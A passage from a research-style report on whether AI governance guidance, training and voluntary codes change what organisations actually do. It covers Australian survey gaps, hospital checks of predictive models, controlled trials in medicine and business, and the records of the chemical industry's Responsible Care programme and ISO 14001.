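The best-known figure on AI policy and practice in Australia comes from Fifth Quadrant's 2025 survey of 418 organisations. When managers rated how well their organisation kept human control over AI, 58% gave a score of at least eight out of ten, but only 23% of the organisations had "specific oversight and control measures". The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (Fifth Quadrant, 2025) presents this 35-point difference as the largest of several gaps between confidence and practice.

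The two questions covered different things. The confidence question was about mechanisms for human control or intervention that deal with errors and unintended consequences, while the full wording of the practice referred to measures designed for systems that learn or act by themselves. An organisation whose AI only drafts letters has little reason to have such measures, and just 37% of the panel used AI agents.

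Another practice on the same list, having mechanisms that let people intervene in critical AI decisions, fits the confidence question better. The share of organisations with these mechanisms was 37%, and using that figure instead cuts the gap to 21 points.

If 58% of organisations were confident and 37% had a way to intervene, then at least 21% were confident without one. That is close to 90 organisations, and the number could be higher because some organisations with a mechanism may not have been confident. In the lowest-scoring band, 40% were highly confident and 17% had a mechanism. Some of this confidence may be justified. A firm that doesn't use AI for critical decisions and whose staff read every draft could reasonably give itself a nine.

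Fifth Quadrant's other pairings also need checking. For testing and monitoring, the firm reports a gap of 33 points, but the figures printed beside it (54% against 34%, and 56% against 31%) give gaps of 20 and 25. For letting people contest decisions, it compares 57% confidence with the 30% that had set up recourse for members of the public harmed by AI. The 36% with a formal process for challenging AI decisions is a more obvious match, and using it reduces the gap from 27 points to 21.

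The survey from the year before had a similar problem. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) reported a "say-do" gap of 49 points between what organisations believed about their AI and what they had done. Part of that gap came from comparing the 84% who said their systems complied with privacy and security rules with the 31% who had reported a security vulnerability in an AI system. The 31% leaves out firms that had found no vulnerability and so had nothing to report.

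Some of the practice figures are probably too high as well. In the 2025 panel, 49% reported that they had "maintained comprehensive documentation of the AI development process", including data sources and model architecture, but only 34% developed AI in-house. Some of the rest had commissioned a system from a contractor, but others may have been counting a vendor's marketing material.

### The same questions put to different people

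Fifth Quadrant later turned the index into an online tool that any organisation could use to score itself and receive a report. Nearly 250 did. Their average score was 44, against 43 for the panel, and Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* treats the match as a sign that both are about right. But the self-assessed scores were more spread out, with only 48% in the two middle bands compared with 71% of the panel, and the answers on individual practices had a different pattern.

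| Practice | Panel, 2025 | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged business leadership on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
| Monitored industry standards | 32% | 47% |
| Set up an AI risk or governance committee | 33% | 45% |
| Set up recourse for people whom AI harms | 30% | 21% |
| Put processes in place to monitor live systems | 33% | 20% |
| Had oversight measures suited to autonomous systems | 23% | 17% |

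The self-assessed group looks much as Meyer and Rowan would predict. In that group, 45% of organisations had a committee and 20% had a robust process for detecting trouble in a live system, so at least a quarter had the committee without the process. In the panel, 33% had a committee and 33% had such a process. This gives no sign that committees were more common than controls, though it does not prove that the same organisations had both.

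Wording may explain part of the difference on monitoring. The panel report's chart describes "robust processes for ongoing monitoring and testing of AI systems". The article on the self-assessment describes processes to detect unintended consequences, emerging risks and model drift (a decline in a model's performance as its input data changes). Far fewer managers could truthfully claim the more detailed version. But the two may be the same question, because Fifth Quadrant shortened several others in its charts. In that case, the 13-point difference comes from who answered.

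Panel members were taking one business survey among many, whereas users of the tool wanted to know how their own organisation was doing. The tool's users rated their organisation's ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of ten on average, while panel members gave theirs 7.4 on a similar question. The lower rating suggests that the tool's users were not trying to impress anyone, so their answers about missing controls deserve some weight. The committee figure deserves less, because an organisation with an AI committee is more likely to have someone who would fill in such a form.

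Panel members may also have answered less carefully. Nearly all of the 45 practices in the panel survey scored between 21% and 42%, including some that take an afternoon and others that take a year. Careless answers would produce this flat pattern and hide any real gap between committees and controls.

### What became of the plans

Organisations that lack a control often say they plan to add it. In the self-assessment, 34% planned to start monitoring for drift and 25% planned oversight for autonomous systems. The two panel surveys offer a rough test of whether organisations carry out such plans, because the 2024 respondents also stated what they intended to do within 12 months.

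| Practice | In place, 2024 | Planned in 2024 | Expected if all plans succeeded | In place, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk or governance committee | 26% | 18% | 44% | 33% |
| Monitoring outcomes for customers or employees | 25% | 22% | 47% | 32% |
| Ongoing auditing and performance monitoring | 31% | 24% | 55% | 31% |
| Oversight measures suited to autonomous systems | 23% | 20% | 43% | 23% |
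| Checking vendors' performance claims | 18% | 13% | 31% | 21% |

Committees became more common during the year, and so did outcome monitoring, which is a real control. Auditing and oversight of autonomous systems stayed at the same level, although at least a fifth of organisations had planned to add them. With samples of this size, a change of less than about six percentage points could be due to chance.

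The table suggests that a stated plan to adopt a control is weak evidence that an organisation will do so. The half credit that Fifth Quadrant's index gives for plans therefore looks generous. The table cannot show that any particular organisation dropped its plan, because the surveys covered different organisations. The 2025 group also included more newcomers to AI.

### Templates filled in after the work was done

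Surveys rarely show what happens to a policy inside an organisation. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI means responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed this directly at a technology organisation in 2023. They sat in on governance and project meetings, joined working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist, and interviewed staff. In all, they collected about 22 hours of observation.

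The organisation had done most of what guidance recommends. Its governance team had written templates with step-by-step instructions, built training modules, coached colleagues one to one and brought in the researchers to help. The data scientists still mostly ignored the process. One of them, filling in a system design template, skipped the parts on fairness and validation and completed only the part on tracing data sources, which she needed for her own task. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team was invited to. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they were mandatory. Another team completed them after the fact, purely to show clients that it had complied.

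Edelman's theory explains that team's behaviour well. The client could see the template but not the thinking that should have gone into it, so the team produced only the template. The theory fits the team's colleagues less well, because they were not trying to impress anyone. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had taught staff to equate responsible AI with race and gender bias, so a project that involved neither seemed to need no assessment. An organisation can therefore end up with symbolic compliance even though its governance team is sincere and its engineers are simply busy.

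The study covered one organisation, and the researchers could not record meetings or watch people at their desks, where staff may have handled risks without calling this responsible AI. The staff were also building systems for clients. A deployer's staff would have even fewer chances to think about a model's design, but might care more about mistakes their own customers would notice.

Since February 2025, Australian government agencies covered by the government's AI policy have had to publish a statement explaining how they use AI. But many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

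### How US hospitals check predictive models

The best data on what deployers in a single sector do comes from American hospitals, because the survey questions are unusually specific and cover what hospitals have done, not just what their policies require. Many hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to deteriorate or to return after discharge. The American Hospital Association asks the person who knows most about health IT at each hospital whether the hospital has evaluated its models for accuracy and bias using its own patients' data, and for what share of its models.

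*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reported results for hospitals that used predictive AI models.

| Check | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

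In 2024, 66% of these hospitals had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating predictive AI, slightly below the share that checked most of their models for accuracy and slightly above the corresponding shares for bias and monitoring. The hospitals do not show the wide gap between committees and controls that appears in the Australian self-assessment. The 82% that evaluated for accuracy includes hospitals that had checked only a few models, but thorough checking rose substantially within a single year.

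At about a fifth of hospitals, the person who knew most about IT answered "don't know" when asked whether anyone had tested the models for bias. Someone in a clinical department may have tested them, but if nobody had, the hospital's oversight of bias existed only on paper.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, counted how many of the three checks each hospital did on most of its models, using a slightly broader group of 1,752 hospitals from the same survey. Some 47% did all three, only 21% did one or two, and 33% did none, though some of that 33% had checked a few models.

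In this group, 66% of hospitals checked most models for accuracy, 53% for bias and 53% after launch. If these choices were unrelated, about 18% would do all three checks and about 8% would do none. The actual shares at both extremes are much higher. A hospital with staff who can run one check can apparently run the others with little extra effort, which suggests that a lack of capability explains the pattern better than a concern for appearances. An organisation that cared only about appearances would be more likely to do one easy check and stop. However, respondents who simply gave the same answer to all three questions could create a similar pattern.

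Checks for accuracy and bias also vary with a hospital's size and resources. Chang and colleagues found that larger, urban and system-owned hospitals were more likely to do them. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites research that found the same of well-resourced health systems, compared with rural hospitals and those serving the most deprived areas.

The Epic Sepsis Model shows what a local check can reveal. It comes from a leading supplier of hospital record systems and warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before any independent evaluation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Combined with its specificity of 83% (the share of patients without sepsis for whom it correctly stayed silent),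 these figures imply the following for every 1,000 stays:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis (about 66) | 22 | 44 |
| Patients without sepsis (about 934) | 159 | 775 |

A hospital could have a committee, a policy and a doctor who reviewed every alert, but this oversight would do nothing for the 44 patients the model missed, because they triggered no alert. Unless staff recognised their illness in some other way, the hospital would be following its rules without protecting them, which is known as means–ends decoupling. The hospital would still count as a success in a survey that asked about human oversight. To find the fault, someone would have to compare the model's output with what happened to the patients.

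Hospitals are unusual deployers because a missed diagnosis can kill someone and most hospitals already employ people who analyse patient data. Non-binding guidance also cannot yet be credited with the improvement in evaluation. Chang and colleagues mention NIST's framework and a set of federal safety guides, but leave these documents' contribution to evaluation as a question for further research.

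### Four explanations for the same gap

An organisation with a committee but no controls may be complying only symbolically, or it may be at an early stage of real change, since a committee takes a week to set up and monitoring may take a year. The rise in hospitals' bias checks supports the second explanation. The flat Australian figures for auditing and autonomous oversight do not, although one year may be too short to judge. Deng and colleagues found that responsible-AI work in technology companies had become more professional and routine over about six years, while support for it remained uneven. That is consistent with either slow progress or a structure that is never fully put into practice.

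A lack of staff could explain the hospital results, but it explains less in Australia. Organisations there with 20 to 99 employees had implemented 13 of the 45 practices on average, compared with 16 for those with 1,000 or more. The smaller organisations were no worse at letting people intervene in AI decisions (39%, against 37% overall). The organisation that Nahar and colleagues studied had a supportive governance team, but other employees still ignored the process. More governance staff may not help if nobody gives the engineers time or a reason to take part.

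Reliance on vendors probably accounts for some missing controls. Two-thirds of the Australian panel used third-party systems, and 80% of the US hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their record system. A deployer may assume, perhaps correctly, that the vendor monitors for drift. If the vendor does, a survey of deployers would record the control as missing even though it exists. Such a survey would also miss cases like the sepsis model, where hospitals relied on a vendor's product that performed badly.

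All four explanations can produce the survey results. Better data would separate them, because they make different predictions about when controls appear and where.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Policies come first and controls follow | An organisation adds controls within a year or two of writing its policy | Answers from the same organisations every year |
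| Too few staff | Controls appear after someone gets time to run them, and well-staffed organisations have few gaps | Hours that staff spend on checks |
| Reliance on vendors | An organisation checks the systems it built and neglects those it bought | A list of checks for each system, including the vendor's own |
| Symbolic compliance | Documents multiply when customers or regulators ask for them, while controls stay the same even in well-staffed organisations | Dates of documents, launches and outside requests |

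Dates may be the easiest evidence to collect. A risk assessment written three months before the broker's chatbot may have influenced how the chatbot works, but one written the week the council asked for a copy probably did not. Nahar and colleagues learned of the late templates by talking to staff, but an auditor could find many such cases by comparing file histories with release dates.

Records of how a deployer uses its controls would be better evidence of changed practice than records that the controls exist. In a survey, an untested off switch and a weekly review that has never led to a correction both count as controls. The broker could report how many transcripts staff read last month, how many wrong answers they found and how many customers they phoned. An employee could invent those numbers, so an outsider would still need to ask the chatbot some flood questions and compare its answers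 with the policies.

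## What do controlled trials show about guidance, training and feedback?

Surveys of firms that have adopted guidance can't rule out that those firms were more careful from the start. In a controlled trial, researchers choose at random which firms receive the guidance, so both groups should have similar proportions of careful and careless firms. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the guidance probably caused the difference.

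Controlled trials of guidance, training and feedback are rare in research on AI practitioners, but medicine has hundreds from decades of testing ways to get clinicians to follow advice.

### Two experiments with software developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, put 11 dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. In one, a developer could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at work. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of the code. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

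The two groups did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. But the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. With *n* people in each group and a share *p* choosing a given answer, the smallest difference that a trial will detect four times out of five is about

2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With about 52 professionals in each group and opinion evenly split, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. On one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code of ethics chose the first option, against 50% of the others. Even that gap was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

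The control group had also read a sentence about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code of ethics added to that sentence. It measured only what people said they would do. Several earlier experiments outside software found that a code reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect.

News stories may have had more influence. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cheated emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written the cheating software, and the other students were more willing to do so. However, this comparison was not randomised, and students who follow such news may already have been more scrupulous.

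*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested advice given to people building AI. About 400 machine-learning engineers wrote programs to predict people's maths performance from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. One group had unrepresentative training data and no advice. A second had the same data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. A third had the same data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative data. The last group had representative data and no advice.

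The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Most engineers who received the paper did not follow it, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. The engineers who understood the paper did reduce bias. But understanding was not randomly assigned, so they may have been more capable engineers who would have done better with any instructions.

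About 80% of the participants were on a university training course and the task was graded homework, so they had good reason to read the paper, but most did not use it. Representative data reduced bias, and about a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had it. A deployer can't choose the training data, but it can choose its supplier, which may matter more than anything it tells its staff.

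### What hundreds of medical trials found

Clinical guidelines recommend, for example, which drug to try first, and doctors can usually depart from them for a good reason. This makes them the closest well-tested parallel to AI guidance. Cochrane, an international network that pools the results of health research, has reviewed four ways to get clinicians to follow such advice.

Cochrane's *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* covers sending clinicians the text, and its *Continuing education meetings and workshops* covers courses and seminars. *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* covers sending a trained person to the clinician's workplace. *Audit and feedback*, the largest of the four Cochrane reviews, covers measuring a clinician's practice against a standard and reporting back the result.

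The table gives the median gain in how often clinicians did what was recommended, compared with a control group. Half of the results fell within the range in the fourth column.

| Method | Studies | Median gain, percentage points | Middle half of results | Evidence up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed materials | 84, of which 32 randomised | 4 | 1 to 9 | February 2019 |
| Educational meetings | 215 randomised | 4 | 0.3 to 13 | November 2016 |
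| Outreach visits | 69 randomised | 5.6 | 3 to 9 | March 2007 |
| Audit and feedback | 292 randomised | 2.7 | 0 to 8.6 | June 2020 |

These figures don't show which methods work better, because the trials covered different tasks and often combined methods. More than half of the groups in the feedback trials also received some education. In eight trials that compared outreach visits directly with another method, usually feedback, the visits worked slightly better.

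The median gain can be small even when a few trials show large gains. The average gain from feedback, weighted by trial size, was 6.2 points, more than double the median. Cochrane found larger gains where clinicians were already performing poorly. Feedback also worked better when it covered the individual rather than the team, compared that person with top performers, came through a respected colleague and included a plan of action. Surprisingly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains.

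The estimated effect of feedback has shrunk over time. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* gives a median of 7 points for Cochrane's 2003 review, and *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* cites 4.3 points for a later review of 140 trials. Part of the fall may come from a change in method, since the reviewers extracted the data again for the latest version. Clinicians may also have improved, which would leave less to gain from feedback.

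The evidence for printed materials is also unsettled. *‘It depends’*, an overview of 86 reviews, includes one review that found they did not improve the knowledge or behaviour of primary care doctors.

### What four points are worth

In an invented example, 100 family doctors each see 50 patients a year who should receive a certain drug, and 60% of these patients get it. After the doctors receive a two-page guideline by post, the share rises by four percentage points, the median effect.

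| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who should get the drug | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Patients who get it | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| Patients who go without | 2,000 | 1,800 |

If the drug prevents one heart attack for every 50 people who take it, treating the extra 200 patients prevents four heart attacks. That is an excellent result for the price of 100 stamps, but nine-tenths of the original problem remains.

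A difference of four heart attacks among 5,000 patients is 0.08 percentage points, which almost no trial could detect. This helps to explain why Cochrane concluded that printed materials probably make little or no difference to patients' health. For educational meetings, the median gain in patient outcomes was only 0.1 points.

The same average could also result from very different behaviour. Every doctor might treat two more patients, or ten doctors might start treating all of theirs while the other 90 ignore the guideline. A follow-up letter makes sense in the first case, but in the second it would be better to find out what persuaded the ten.

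### Advice to businesses

Trials with firms are fewer, and their results range from no effect to a very large one. *Technical appendix* (Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,186 small and medium businesses. Some saw no advice on cyber security, while others read short advice as plain text, an infographic, or an infographic after a quiz question.

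Advice made people more likely to firmly intend to update their software (87% of those who saw any advice, against 79% of those who saw none) and to back up their data (88% against 82%). It barely changed overall scores on a test of spotting fake emails (72% against 70%), though the quiz group did somewhat better. Plain text worked about as well as the designed versions.

Three weeks later, between 78% and 84% of each advised group said they were backing up their data regularly, compared with 82% of the control group. *password123* (2021), the main report by the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, concludes that advice alone is not enough to change behaviour. That may be right, but this trial can't show it. Only about 230 businesses answered the follow-up, which left 50 to 63 in each group, so the trial would usually have missed any improvement smaller than about 20 percentage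 points. The businesses had also volunteered for a cyber security survey and were already doing well, with 91% of the control group updating their software.

A German experiment had a much larger effect. For *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), Maass, Stöver and colleagues scanned for German websites that used Google Analytics, a visitor-tracking tool, without the setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses. A German court had held this omission to be a breach of privacy law. The researchers wrote to a random selection of the 4,594 website owners in the study, varying the sender, the wording and whether the message came by letter or email. They also gave owners a web tool to check whether a fix had worked.

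Within about two months, 56.6% of the owners the researchers contacted had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2% of those they did not contact. The legal argument helped, as 76.3% of owners fixed the fault after a university law group wrote to them presenting it as a legal problem. The researchers mistakenly mentioned fines in all the law group's reminder letters, so this figure may overstate the effect of a milder letter.

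Among website owners who received emails from computer scientists that warned only about privacy, 33.9% still fixed the problem, nearly 25 percentage points more than in the control group. The emails named a specific fault on the recipient's own site, and it was simple to fix. In a later survey, 19.5% of the owners who replied had not known that their site used Google Analytics, so the message gave them new information. The measurement is also unusually reliable, because the researchers scanned the sites four times a day instead of asking the owners.

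In *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024) studied home-care services in 96 Norwegian municipalities. Some received a labour inspection, some sent managers and staff representatives to a single workshop led by inspectors, and the rest received neither. Over the next year and a half, the researchers found no significant effect of either approach on employees' health or sick leave.

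Only 42% of employees answered the trial's first questionnaire, about two-thirds of those later dropped out, and the pandemic began a few months after the visits. The sick-leave records had no such dropout, but the control group had taken more sick leave before the trial started. A workshop also has to change a manager's decisions, and then working conditions, before it can affect health outcomes such as back pain. That process may have stalled early. *Emotional dissonance and mental health among home-care workers*, which uses data from the same project, reports no notable differences in psychosocial working conditions either.

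### From clinicians to deployers

Sending deployers a general AI guide would probably raise the share who follow a recommended practice by a few percentage points at most. Suppose 30% of 10,000 firms test their chatbots before launch. If a government posted a guide to every firm and achieved the median gain for printed materials, four percentage points, 400 more firms would test. If it only put the guide on a website and one firm in five read it, 80 more would. Britain's NCSC, the government's cyber security agency, cites research showing that official advice reaches too few small organisations and does not enable them to act.

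By the formula above, the researchers would need about 2,100 firms in each group to detect even the four-point gain. Splitting Fifth Quadrant's panel of 418 in two would give them 209 per group, about a tenth of that.

Clinicians are also better placed to use guidance than most deployers. They share years of training and usually already know how to do what a guideline recommends. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) points out that people can know human oversight matters without knowing what form it should take or who should do it. A doctor can start prescribing a different drug tomorrow, but a broker that wants to test its chatbot needs the manager's time, an experienced colleague's knowledge and the vendor's cooperation.

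Medical guidance has stronger evidence behind it than AI safety guidance. Researchers have usually tested a recommended drug on patients, so prescribing it more often should improve health. Nobody has comparable evidence on how much harm a written AI policy or a named accountable director prevents.

Medicine also has records, such as prescriptions and test orders, that show what a clinician did and make feedback possible, while most deployers keep no count of their AI's mistakes. Deployers' low starting points could help them, since the clinicians who were doing badly improved most, but a clinic that falls short of a standard at least has someone measuring the shortfall.

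The German result is the most encouraging for AI, but it applies only to faults an outsider can see. A regulator could scan for chatbots that don't identify themselves as AI and write to each owner with the exact page and the fix, but a scan could not show whether anyone reads the transcripts. For wrong answers, a trade body could borrow from the feedback trials. It could put the same 50 questions to every member's chatbot, then send each broker its own score, the best brokers' scores and the three answers to correct first.

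## What did voluntary codes achieve in other industries?

Most trials with firms have tested one piece of advice over weeks or months. Whole industries have run voluntary codes for decades, and a few, above all chemicals, have records of harm that outsiders could analyse. Because firms chose whether to join, none of the studies of these codes is a controlled trial, and each estimate depends on how the researchers accounted for differences between firms that joined and firms that did not.

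### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that people who lived away from chemical plants did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

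The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices, but no targets for emissions. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a firm could satisfy by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm, but in the programme's first decade it never expelled one for falling short of the codes.

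King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with the rest of the industry, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Plants had to report their toxic releases to the EPA. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far it was above or below the prediction, so that a big plant in a dirty line of business did not score badly for those reasons alone.

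In 1990, members were larger and better known than other chemical firms, and they polluted more than their size and products would predict. Over the next six years they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it relies on firms that joined or left, and membership rose only from 130 firms to 160.

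Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. Responsible Care may have shifted public attention to firms outside it. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would make their emissions look higher than they were.

### Adverse selection and free riding

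When firms share a reputation, each has a reason to free ride, which means letting the others do the work of improving it. In a hypothetical example, 100 equal-sized companies share their industry's reputation. If one company spends $1 million on cleaner plants, the value of that reputation rises by $3 million, spread evenly over all 100. The company gets back $30,000 and loses $970,000. If every company cleaned up, each would spend $1 million and get back $3 million, but each would do better still by leaving the spending to the other 99.

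In general, if cleaning up costs *c* and benefits the industry by *B*, one of *n* equal firms will do it unprompted only when

*B* / *n* > *c*

In this example, firms would act without a penalty only if there were fewer than three of them. A firm that received more than a third of the benefit would also act alone, which may be why companies such as DuPont were willing to lead. Otherwise, the association needs a penalty of more than $970,000 for shirking, and American competition law often limits the penalties a trade association can impose.

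Adverse selection can occur when outsiders can't tell a code's good members from its bad ones. A company with a poor record gains the most from a badge that makes it look like everyone else, and after an accident it can argue that it followed accepted practice. Bad firms therefore join to hide, which makes the badge less useful to good firms. King and Lenox found that members were dirtier, as this predicts, but found no sign that dirty firms were rushing in after 1990 or that clean ones were leaving.

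Free riding also explains why such codes are unusual. As Jennifer Nash points out in a survey of American trade-association codes, firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits without joining. Associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

### Later tests, and outside certification

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of joining a voluntary code from differences between the firms that join and those that don't. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method requires a factor that makes a firm more likely to join but does not itself change pollution at the plant being studied. One factor they used was the situation of the firm's other plants. For example, if Dow faces pressure over a plant in New Jersey, the whole company has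 more reason to join, but that pressure does not itself change pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

One study estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of reductions. Its exact size is doubtful, because an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found no average reduction in pollution per employee, with increases of 7% to 9% only in some versions of the air-pollution analysis. Neither version found the fall in pollution that the code was meant to produce.

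The programme appears to have done better on accidents. Estimates for the same years suggest that joining prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gives a reduction of only 0.66, or about 15% from the same starting point. A code with no penalties is more likely to work where firms already have a reason to follow it. They have one with accidents, because an explosion damages the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

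In 2002 the association announced a reform that required members to have a management system for environment, health, safety and security, and to have it certified by independent auditors from 2005. Critics had long asked for outside checks, and King and Lenox had hoped these would let the programme fulfil its promise. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* credits their research with directly helping it do so.

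*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared plants owned by members of a voluntary programme with other chemical plants, before and after third-party certification was introduced. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

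The auditors checked that a company had goals, procedures and reviews but did not hold it to an emissions limit, so a firm with a heavily polluting plant could pass if its system was well documented. Members also chose their own auditors, which created the same conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat.

### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, published in 1996, is the environmental counterpart of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. A site reviews its environmental practices, writes a plan, decides who is responsible for what and usually pays an outside auditor to certify the result. In the standard's early years, certification cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site. The standard did not require a site to show that it had polluted less or broken fewer rules.

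In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash tested whether certified sites obeyed the law better than other sites. They studied 3,709 American sites subject to clean-air rules, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001, and counted the months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed each site as out of compliance. Certified sites were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year.

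Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification reduced the time sites spent out of compliance by about 25 days a year, from about 67 days to 42. This estimate depends on a correction for which sites joined. Sites that always or never obeyed the rules rarely sought a certificate, while those with mixed records were the most likely to apply. Potoski and Prakash therefore first modelled the decision to join, then estimated how the joiners would have done without the certificate.

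The large estimate is only as reliable as this reconstruction, which assumes that a site's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to certify. That is defensible, because American air rules mostly specify equipment and procedures, but a badly run plant might well pollute more and break more rules. The result held when the researchers relaxed the assumption, though the model then depended more on its statistical form. They also lacked data on the sites' other voluntary programmes. A gain of four to 25 days seems a fair reading, and even the upper figure is modest given the cost of certification.

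Other studies also support the standard. *Covenants with weak swords*, by the same two political scientists, found that certified sites cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* found that the standard attracted companies that were already cleaner and led them to improve further.

The gains from voluntary codes are probably uneven. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied makers of cars and other transport equipment. Certification cut on-site toxic releases only among the heaviest 10% of polluters. It did not reduce the waste that plants sent elsewhere, so a plant could improve its own record partly by moving waste off site.

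An average can also hide firms that certify and then do little. Olivier Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), based on case studies of nine certified organisations, described much of the activity as ceremony, with work on documents peaking before the auditor's visit. Case studies cannot show how common this symbolic compliance is, but it would help explain why outside audits produce modest gains in one programme and none in another.

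### Pooling the programmes

In 2008, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides made the best-known early attempt to pool the evidence. They found that firms in voluntary environmental programmes improved no more than firms outside them, and that programmes in which firms monitored themselves did particularly badly.

In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes. They found that participants' environmental performance depended on how rigorously a programme was governed, and that well-governed programmes also improved financial performance. This helps to explain why Responsible Care and ISO 14001 had different results. But rigorous programmes may also attract firms that expect to pass, and pooling studies does not correct for this selection effect if the original studies didn't.

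Coglianese and Nash (2016) reviewed research on voluntary programmes in *Motivating Without Mandates* and concluded that the studies that detected an effect generally found a small one. They regard these programmes as a modest supplement to regulation.

### Firms that promise to police themselves

The EPA has encouraged companies to find, report and fix their own violations in return for lighter penalties. In *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to learn when promises to do this lead to better compliance.

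Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. One possible explanation is that firms under close inspection expect their conduct to be noticed, while firms that are directly threatened learn that signing is enough to remove the threat. In related work, the two researchers found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations after a recent inspection.

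Firms with poor records were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on firms' existing good intentions but cannot replace enforcement. By contrast, ISO 14001 certification helped sites with perfect records slightly less than it helped the whole sample, though the difference of about four days a year is too small to support a strong conclusion. An annual audit might also keep a weak firm working on a promise it would otherwise drop.

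### Britain's code for connected devices

In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, doorbells and baby monitors. The first three were to stop using universal default passwords, to give people a way to report security flaws and to keep software updated.

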